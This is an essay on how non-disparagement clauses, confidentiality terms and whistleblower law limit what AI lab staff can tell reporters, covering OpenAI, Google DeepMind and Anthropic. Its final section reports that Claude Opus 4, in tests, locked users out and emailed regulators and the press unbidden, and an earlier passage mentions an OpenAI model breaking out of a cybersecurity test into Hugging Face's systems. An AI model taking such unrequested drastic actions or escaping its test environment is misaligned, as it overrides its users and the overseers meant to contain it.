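Companies control who speaks partly because outsiders treat an employee's opinion as the company's. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted that he thought the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes two common reactions. Some people thought the post was a disastrous communications mistake, and others thought Anthropic was using fear as marketing before it sold shares to the public. Both groups treated the post as company publicity, even though Hubinger had more or less said it was his own view.

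His number wasn't unusual. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton had given 10 to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mentioned 25% the year before. A press office could reasonably conclude from this that being accurate and agreeing with the boss doesn't protect an employee.

Something similar happened to staff at other labs. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that if he could coordinate a worldwide slowdown in AI capabilities, he "would likely press that magic button". Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, took this as a sign of momentum at a lab that had been quieter about such proposals, though he noted that, as far as he knew, Roon was not in its senior leadership. That month people also argued over a post by a Google DeepMind policy employee and compared it with what Hassabis had said.

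The labs don't seem to publish their rules on talking to reporters, so the best guide to how those rules differ is what their employees say in public. Hubinger's post suggests that Anthropic tolerates, or at least tolerated then, an employee saying that the company has no plan for its central problem. Roon's shows that an OpenAI employee could publicly wish for a slowdown. But even a strict press office may forgive a post more easily than an unapproved interview, and neither post shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have arranged an interview with a worried researcher if a reporter had asked for one.

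Some staff have asked for clearer protection. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) covered an open letter in which current and former employees called on AI companies to let people raise concerns about risk in public. They pointed out that the companies have a lot of information about their systems' abilities and protections that nobody else has. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name. He also stated publicly that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers, which kept many readers from assuming that he did.

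The risk that one person's guess will pass for company policy is a good reason to use disclaimers, and perhaps to ask staff to warn the press office before they talk, but it is a weaker reason to refuse interviews. If only approved people speak, readers have even more reason to treat whatever an employee says as the company line. Professors often disagree with their universities without anyone treating it as a communications disaster, because people are used to it.

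Untrained speakers do get misquoted, which is the other argument for control. But official, carefully reviewed documents are misquoted too, as Google DeepMind found in April 2025.

### The April 2025 safety paper

By then the lab had been talking about extinction in public for nearly two years. Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim, another of the lab's senior executives, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The Center said it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Voicing them must have become a little easier for DeepMind's staff, since a press office can hardly forbid a researcher to repeat what the chief executive has signed. In an interview that year, Shah said that people had become somewhat more receptive to arguments about risk now that AGI felt closer.

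DeepMind's April 2025 paper sets out in 145 pages how the lab plans to prevent significant harm to humanity. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, lists the paper's four kinds of risk: people misusing an AI, an AI itself acting as an adversary, accidents caused by the world's complexity, and conflicting incentives leading to harm that no single person or system intended. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called DeepMind "typically quite understated" and was struck that it considered AGI by 2030 a real possibility.

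To define "severe harm", the paper gave existential risks "that permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples and left society to decide about less extreme cases. In *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) opened her report by saying that, according to Google DeepMind, human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". The quotation is accurate, but in the article an example from a definition reads like part of a forecast. No untrained speaker was involved. If a long paper from a large team can't prevent this, media training probably can't either, and a researcher on the phone could at least have told the reporter what the sentence meant.

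The picture with the article showed Hassabis. Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and other working safety researchers were among those who did much of the work, but Legg, by then the lab's chief AGI scientist, explained it to the press. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), he presented the paper as neither a recipe for safety nor a reason to despair, and said that AGI "can and should be regulated". Legg was a good choice because he is an author of the paper and has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone, but he was also a co-founder whom reporters already knew.

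In August 2026 Ibrahim, now chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction were "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss them. If Maini is right about the earlier years, Google DeepMind has almost completely reversed its approach to the subject. Who gets to raise it with a newspaper has changed much less, since Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim are all senior figures. Shah's podcast is the main exception, and its audience already cares about AI safety.

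Extinction is also an easier subject for a company than its own conduct, because every lab can share the blame for a danger to humanity. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, alleges that senior managers ignored warnings about a Pentagon contract and that the contract has no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance by AI. Current staff would find it harder to publish such claims. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that some in London were frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say.

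## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

A company's press office has no power over researchers who have left, so OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract promising never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from about the end of May 2024, dates the practice to at least 2017 and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. The contract also barred signatories from mentioning it, so few people outside the company knew about it until May 2024.

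### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share of the company's ownership. Equity vests in stages, and once it has vested, employees think of it as theirs, like last year's salary. But OpenAI wasn't on the stock market, so staff could sell only when the company organised a sale, known as a tender offer.

Employees who resigned from OpenAI received long, complicated exit papers. According to documents obtained by the news site Vox, anyone with vested equity had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

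Those who signed promised never to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". That would cover statements to a newspaper. The clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so presumably a true statement could break it. Anyone who broke the clause would owe OpenAI "all damages" the company might incur, with no upper limit.

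A separate clause required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". This secrecy may have misled the press more than the ban on criticism did. A former employee who had signed couldn't tell a reporter why she had no comment, so her silence looked like contentment. She also couldn't warn former colleagues, many of whom didn't know what they would have to sign when they left.

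People signed because OpenAI threatened to take back their equity. Most companies give extra severance pay to departing employees who promise not to criticise them, but OpenAI offered people equity they already owned. When one former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer, the company stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him instead that he couldn't take part in future tender offers, which meant he might never be able to sell his shares. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

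The agreement may not have been enforceable. Beth Barnes, who had signed it and was head of research at METR by 2024, commented under the forum post that it probably wasn't, according to her more recent legal advice. But that was little help to someone who had seven days to decide and could lose most of their savings.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 without signing the company's exit agreement. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". A forum user, simeon_c, suggested that funders of AI safety should reward him, and asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value, but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least".

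*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 in everything else.

In exchange he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but using only information that was already public, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He couldn't have told a reporter the result of an unpublished test, or what a manager said about it.

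Although he was willing to give up most of his family's wealth for the right to speak, he wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

In the end he doesn't seem to have lost the money. According to simeon_c, press coverage pushed OpenAI into giving back his equity. He couldn't have counted on that when he refused, and neither could anyone else deciding whether to sign.

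### How the story came out

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Sutskever's public statement was polite. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and several days later he added that he was worried about the company's attitude to safety. People who followed the company wondered why so few former employees would explain their departures.

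On 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) explained why former OpenAI employees weren't speaking out. She had seen the exit agreement, which banned them from criticising the company for life. Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed what refusing to sign cost him. Piper didn't need anyone who had signed to go on the record, because the document itself showed the terms. simeon_c guessed that the forum thread about Kokotajlo's equity had probably given her some early leads.

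An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman apologised the next day. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he hadn't known about it and should have, and repeated that OpenAI had never used it. That last claim may well be true, because a threat rarely has to be carried out if it persuades nearly everyone to sign.

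Altman's claim not to have known about the equity provision is harder to accept. Documents that Vox published on 22 May show that in April 2023 he signed the founding papers of the company that held the staff's equity. These papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity of people who didn't sign an exit agreement, and to decide who could sell. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but the documents show that he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule.

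Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They show at least that he had the chance to know, although chief executives sometimes sign things they haven't read. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted a declaration in which one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, and the case was bitter, so his accusation doesn't settle the matter. Still, former staff were criticising OpenAI under their own names within a year of the apology.

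### Whom OpenAI released

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the person leaving.

OpenAI didn't say how many people this exception covered. The number was probably small, since mutual promises are typically negotiated by senior people with good lawyers. But those senior people are also the former employees a reporter would most like to call.

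OpenAI did not release everyone on the same terms. Some people received an email which said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Others received one that freed them only from the non-disparagement clause and from a promise not to recruit former colleagues. One former employee, who had left before the equity threats began, wanted to announce the release but realised that the secrecy clause might still apply, and so asked for permission to say that the agreement had existed. OpenAI agreed. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so an email from the company might not count.

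*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked all former staff who were free to speak to say so. When it appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released from their non-disparagement agreements. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them and Alice doesn't, her silence becomes slightly stronger evidence that she is still bound, but the evidence is weak because she may not read the forum.

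OpenAI also didn't firmly promise to let its critics sell their equity. It told Vox that former employees had "historically" been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

### The letter of June 2024

Two weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter that Nanda signed. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

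1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise these concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
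4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it before publishing anything confidential. Employees would then take secrets to a newspaper only as a last resort. But they could raise a concern with anyone, at any time, if it revealed no intellectual property.

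This would let most staff say much more than they can now. Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explains the difference between trade secrets and confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret is information that would help a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is anything about the company that isn't public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no commercial advantage. A researcher who tells a reporter that her team asked for a longer test and didn't get one has probably revealed no trade secret, but she has revealed confidential information.

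The names at the bottom of the letter are the most useful evidence in it.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

The thirteen signatories are a tiny, self-selected sample, but six of the eight who had left their jobs gave their names, compared with only one of the five still employed. Most of the former OpenAI staff signed openly, even though the company's exit agreement restricted them. The four current OpenAI staff, who would be subject to that agreement only if they left, all withheld their names. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, and that some of them feared retaliation.

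Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist at Berkeley, endorsed the letter. Even researchers asking for the right to speak for themselves thought endorsements from famous people were worth having.

### The complaint to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In July 2024 it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July asking the SEC's chair to enforce those rules quickly and aggressively.

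Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, says the complaint asked the SEC to defend employees' right to report concerns "to federal authorities". If the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have stopped OpenAI from punishing an employee who called the SEC, but it wouldn't have helped one who called *The Washington Post*, which was the first to report the letter.

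The Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed. He, too, was concerned with reports to regulators, but part of his evidence came from newspapers, including a *Post* story in which employees described OpenAI rushing its safety tests before launching its GPT-4o model.

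### What US law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. They may not protect safety researchers who warn that a model is dangerous, because releasing it may be legal. California has since passed a whistleblower law for AI workers, and Grassley has proposed a federal one.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
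| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees; a version from June 2026 adds contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
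| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to look into the problem | Federal authorities, Congress, and people with authority inside the company |
| Does this include reporters? | No | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Suppose a researcher at a lab finds that a new model can give expert help with making a biological weapon, and her employer still plans to release it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) allows her to tell the attorney general and bars the company from punishing her or using a contract to stop her. If the company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the firing, it has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. These protections are strong, but she has none of them under SB 53 if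 she tells a reporter the same thing.

The law may even make it harder for the press to hear about her warning. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records act, so reporters can't request them, and the attorney general publishes only anonymised totals. This confidentiality is reasonable because the reports could identify the people who made them or describe how to misuse a model.

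SB 53 also leaves out quite a few safety researchers. It applies only to companies that train very large models, which excludes the staff of METR and Apollo Research. A lab researcher who studies how models work inside but has no formal duty to handle incidents might have to argue that the law covers her. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions before passing the bill.

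The threshold is also high. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill partly because it has no such figure. They cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have struggled to show that it threatened 50 lives, but could more easily have called it a substantial and specific danger.

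Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But in their example, the person who takes a warning outside the company takes it to a government body rather than a journalist.

SB 53 could also lose its force before a federal replacement arrives, because it does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the state that stood to lose most from President Trump's order against state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft from two House members that would override such laws for three years. In October 2026, the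 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed California, New York and Illinois among the states that had enacted laws on the most powerful models.

Lawmakers have a reason to favour regulators over reporters: a regulator can demand documents, check the claim and keep a dangerous detail secret, while a newspaper can do only some of this. But the law can also protect people who talk to the press. The federal law for government workers uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights. Neither of the measures for AI workers offers comparable protection.

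### How much the agreements explain

The exit agreements probably kept a fair number of former OpenAI employees out of the news before May 2024. They explain much less about why working researchers at OpenAI were rarely quoted. Those researchers answered to the press office and were bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining. Current staff also had reason to fear for their equity, since the company's equity papers let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it fired to zero. But many employees seem to have learned about these papers from Vox, so that fear probably didn't keep them quiet before then.

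The agreements could also have affected researchers elsewhere. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists former OpenAI staff who had moved to senior jobs at Anthropic, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. It doesn't establish that all of them had signed, and several people came off the list after saying they hadn't. But if even a few had signed, reporters looking for an independent opinion of OpenAI could have called someone who had secretly promised not to criticize it.

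One commenter doubted that this made much difference, because people who evaluate AI companies or advise governments already avoid criticising a particular company in public, so as not to seem partisan. Barnes's account also suggests that it made little difference. She had signed the agreement, but couldn't remember ever worrying about the financial penalties and had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism.

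She still thought many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle of people they trusted. She blamed three other things. Confidentiality agreements cover anything a researcher has seen inside a company. Labs also have informal power, and can become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers want to remain neutral experts rather than become campaigners.

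Barnes is only one person, and someone who had felt threatened might have been less willing to say so under her own name. But her explanation accounts for the signatures on the June letter better than the exit agreements do. The four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously, even though the company had already announced that it was dropping the non-disparagement clause.

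## Google DeepMind's ban on criticism

On 3 November 2026, two and a half years after OpenAI promised to drop its non-disparagement clause, *The Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind had one as well. The story was about staff in London whose contracts forbade them to criticise Google even after they left, and who wanted the company to delete the ban.

### The clause and the protest

The *Post*'s evidence was one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Both employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The contract set no end date for the ban, so in principle it lasted for life, according to Spider's Web's Polish account of the story, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

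The news sites that retold the story describe the clause but don't quote it, so its limits are unclear. It might cover any unfavourable remark or, like OpenAI's, only statements made in a way likely to damage the company's reputation. Google also hasn't disclosed how many people are subject to the clause, as Radar Digital points out in *Google DeepMind* (2026).

OpenAI's staff received their agreement when they left, with their equity at stake. At DeepMind, many people accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins. They were probably least likely at that point to imagine wanting to criticise the company.

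Some DeepMind employees seem to have forgotten the ban on criticism in their contracts or never noticed it. Two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which led British colleagues to check their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised it openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. That number comes from the employees who spoke to the *Post*, so it is a rough estimate from one side of the dispute.

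The protesters wanted Google to remove the clause from contracts that staff had already signed. They argued that it could stop researchers from warning people about the technology they build. "The public wants to know and deserves to know," one of them told the *Post*.

Google might not be able to enforce a lifetime ban in court, but one employee thought that in that case its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". It probably does intimidate them. Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that Google would sue her over a critical quote, and that defending herself would cost £200,000 even if she won. Her expected legal cost from giving the quote is £4,000, and all she gains is the satisfaction of having said it.

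The claim about Google's motive is weaker. Companies often reuse standard contract terms for years without thinking about them, and a clause can frighten people even if nobody meant it to.

### What Google changed

A Google executive told the company's British staff in early November that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had recently removed the part of its contracts for new staff that extended the ban beyond their employment. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," the spokesperson said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google added that staff could report concerns internally.

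| | Older contracts | New contracts |
|---|---|---|
| While the person works at Google | Ban applies | Ban apparently still applies |
| After the person leaves | Ban is still in the contract, but Google says it won't enforce it | No ban |

Google doesn't seem to have changed the older contracts since. If it doesn't intend to use the clause against former staff, it could release them all from it in a short signed letter. An English court might well hold Google to an executive's assurance if a former employee had relied on it. But a later executive could withdraw the assurance, and people deciding today whether to talk to a reporter can't know who will be running Google in ten years.

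Both concessions apply only to people who have left DeepMind. A safety researcher who still works there remains under the ban and also needs the press office's permission to give an interview. Many employers would object to staff criticising them in a newspaper, so the clause's ban on current staff is less unusual than its lifetime ban. But it better explains why reporters rarely quote working researchers.

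Google has some reason for caution, but it doesn't seem to justify a lifetime ban. Spider's Web points out that an employee who criticises the company isn't necessarily impartial, and may misjudge a risk or not know the whole business context. A reporter can deal with this by calling other people and asking the company for its side.

### Sofia Liguori

The clause became public because of a dispute that had little to do with AI safety research. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through the power grid. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to Israel. Google has said that its work with Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified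 military uses. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

Liguori first tried to raise this inside the company. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She began posting links to news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. Her experience is a reason to be careful about Google's claim that staff can raise concerns through internal channels, although those channels may work better for technical safety problems than for political ones.

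In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the deal. She stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, took sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasted her with the AI researchers who had quit over fears that AI might someday turn against humanity.

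She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the clause. She had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". There is no sign that Google has sued her.

A ban on criticising the company covers criticism on any subject, so a safety researcher who says the company skipped a test breaks it just as an engineer who objects to a cloud contract does. Google's encouragement of open dialogue about safety doesn't help much, unless the clause contains an exception for safety that nobody has mentioned. But because the ban covers everything, Liguori's fight over Gaza and the Pentagon also benefited any safety researchers who later leave DeepMind. On 21 October the machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety, as well as about AI in warfare, because of their contracts. Ette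 Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) reproduces his post.

Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to change its position on former staff. The executive's assurance came about two weeks after she resigned, which is consistent with that account. But it also came in the same week as the *Post*'s story, and a call from a national newspaper can be enough to prompt such a change.

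It is less clear how many people the clause had kept quiet before then. Kirsch's post suggests that some staff knew about it and worried. Others found it only when they looked, so it can't have deterred them earlier. The publicity may even have made the clause more intimidating for a couple of weeks, until Google promised not to enforce it against former staff.

Some coverage was also unclear about what the staff were asking for. The A.V. Club called the clause a nondisclosure agreement, but deleting the clause would not by itself allow a former researcher to reveal an unpublished test result.

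### What British law protects

British whistleblowing law allows such criticism in some cases. Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added in 1998, applies in England, Wales and Scotland. It covers "protected disclosures", and whether a disclosure is protected depends on what the worker discloses and to whom.

The worker has to disclose information, and she must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. She must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show at least one of these things:

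- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list with effect from 6 April 2026. The wrongdoing can be past, ongoing or likely to happen. The worker can be mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable. The danger can be to a single person, which is a much lower threshold than California's.

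The worker then has to take the information to the right place. The easiest choices are her employer and a lawyer advising her. She can also go to a "prescribed person", an official or body the government has listed for a particular kind of wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, from the British government, gives the example of reporting breaches of equality law to the Equality and Human Rights Commission. To report to a prescribed person, she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that her information is substantially true. It isn't obvious which body a researcher should approach about a dangerous ability in an AI model.

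If she meets these conditions, her employer cannot lawfully dismiss or otherwise punish her for the disclosure. The protection starts on her first day in the job, according to the human resources body CIPD, and can continue after she leaves.

She can't sign this protection away. Section 43J of the Act, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes a term in an agreement "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The section covers any agreement between worker and employer, so a company can't avoid it by moving the promise from the employment contract to a separate document. Without this rule, every employer could put a waiver in its standard contract, and the law would protect only people with enough bargaining power to refuse.

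The words "in so far as" also limit the rule, which removes a ban on criticism only where the ban would block a protected disclosure. The ban still applies to any other criticism.

### Going to a newspaper

The law is stricter about disclosures to the press. *UK guide to managing whistleblowing at work*, from the law firm Linklaters, summarises the extra conditions. The worker must believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for gain, so someone who sells her story to a newspaper is unlikely to have protection. It must also be reasonable to tell the person she chose. She must already have told her employer or a prescribed person, or believe that telling them would lead to reprisals or the destruction of evidence.

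She can skip that last condition if the matter is "exceptionally serious". A model that could help someone kill thousands of people would presumably qualify. But an employment tribunal decides whether it does after the story is in print, when she may already have lost her job.

Even so, a British researcher has more protection than an American one, because neither California's law nor the proposed federal one protects an AI worker who talks to a reporter.

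A DeepMind safety researcher might tell a newspaper, "In March our new model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 11 of 40 trials, and my manager deleted the result from our safety report." She would be giving information that tends to show a danger to people's health or safety. It would also tend to show deliberate concealment, but only because the deleted result was about a danger. The concealment category wouldn't apply if her manager had hidden that the model was bad at chess.

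Suppose also that she complained to her department head in April and nothing happened, that she takes no money, and that she gives the newspaper the numbers but not the instructions. The law would then probably protect her, and neither the ban on criticism nor her confidentiality terms could stop her. Google could still dispute this, for example by arguing that the instructions were already on the internet and so the result showed no new danger.

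Suppose she instead says, "I think Google is moving too fast, and people are going to get hurt." A disclosure has to contain information and not merely an allegation, according to a note on the legal database Lexis+. Her statement is an opinion with almost no information in it, so the law doesn't protect it, whether she tells a reporter or her own manager. The ban on criticism applies in full while she works at Google. If she has left under an older contract, she has to rely on the executive's assurance.

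She could strengthen her legal position by adding facts, such as that the company cut its testing period from six weeks to one, but these facts are probably confidential. Giving only her opinion would break just the ban on criticism. Adding the facts may give her full protection, but if a tribunal finds that she failed one of the conditions for going to the press, she will also have broken her duty of confidentiality. A cautious researcher therefore has a reason to give a reporter her opinion without the evidence for it, which makes the quote less useful.

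A legal change due in 2027 will void any agreement that stops a worker from making allegations or disclosures about harassment or discrimination, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The change won't cover allegations about AI or apply to agreements that people have already signed.

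## A safety finding that lost its conditions in the news

Even when a safety researcher is free to talk and has published all the evidence, the public may see only part of it. This happened in May 2025 to Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, after he described a test result on X. Reporters quoted him accurately, but his post had left out the main condition, and several headlines left out more.

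### What Anthropic found

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and published a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. Under the heading "High-agency behavior", Anthropic reported that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action on its own, locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement about what it had found.

It did this frequently in tests where the users were doing something egregiously wrong and the model had access to a command line, which let it control a computer by typing commands. In these tests, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) also included something like "take initiative" or "act boldly".

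In the card's main example, Opus 4 was managing information for an imaginary drug company when an employee asked it a simple question. While answering, it came across a plan to report 87 serious adverse events from a drug trial instead of the true 142. Before the user could step in, it emailed the US drug regulator and a government inspector, copying the news organisation ProPublica. Its system prompt included the instruction to "follow your conscience to make the right decision".

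Anthropic called this sort of whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle", but worried that the model might do the same with incomplete or misleading information, and so advised users to be careful with such instructions.

The card also has numbers that would be easy to misuse. Anthropic had an AI model play the user in 414 conversations with Opus 4 and make up both the tools Opus 4 could use and their results. In 58 of the conversations, or 14%, an automated classifier found surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. The rate for three other Claude models was 9 to 11%. The 14% isn't how often Opus 4 reports its users, because the 58 cases include every kind of surprising action and researchers had written many of the scenarios to provoke trouble. As Anthropic pointed out, the model won't blow the whistle unless someone puts it in a situation where there is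 wrongdoing.

Anthropic also reports in the card that it saw similar, somewhat less extreme actions when the system prompt was subtler. This makes the finding look worse, because the instruction to act boldly didn't have to be as blunt as in the drug-company example.

### From the post to the headlines

According to VentureBeat, a technology news site that preserved the text, Bowman's post began, "If it thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral". He gave the example of faking data in a drug trial and wrote that the model would use command-line tools to contact the press and regulators, or lock the user out.

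He kept the seriousness of the wrongdoing but left out the instruction to act boldly and the fact that all this had happened in tests. He also wrote "you", which probably made it easier for someone who used Claude at work to read the post as a warning about their own computer.

Many software developers objected. One former SpaceX designer wrote that Opus would "CALL THE POLICE or LOCK YOU OUT OF YOUR COMPUTER" if it detected anything illegal. A better objection came from another developer, who wrote that language models commonly mistake harmless requests, such as one for a spicy mayo recipe, for dangerous ones, and asked why anyone would use a model that might act on the mistake.

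VentureBeat reported the backlash on the day of the post. Its original headline still appears on the Ground News page *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus feature that contacts authorities, press*, which collects coverage from several outlets. The word "feature" wrongly implied that Anthropic had built the behaviour on purpose. VentureBeat later changed it to "behavior" and added a correction. The original headline also shortened "egregiously immoral" to "immoral".

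Another headline on the Ground News page called Claude "a snitch" that "will alert police and press if users ask it to do something illegal". In the drug-company test, the user hadn't asked for anything illegal. The model found the fraud on its own while working on a loosely related question.

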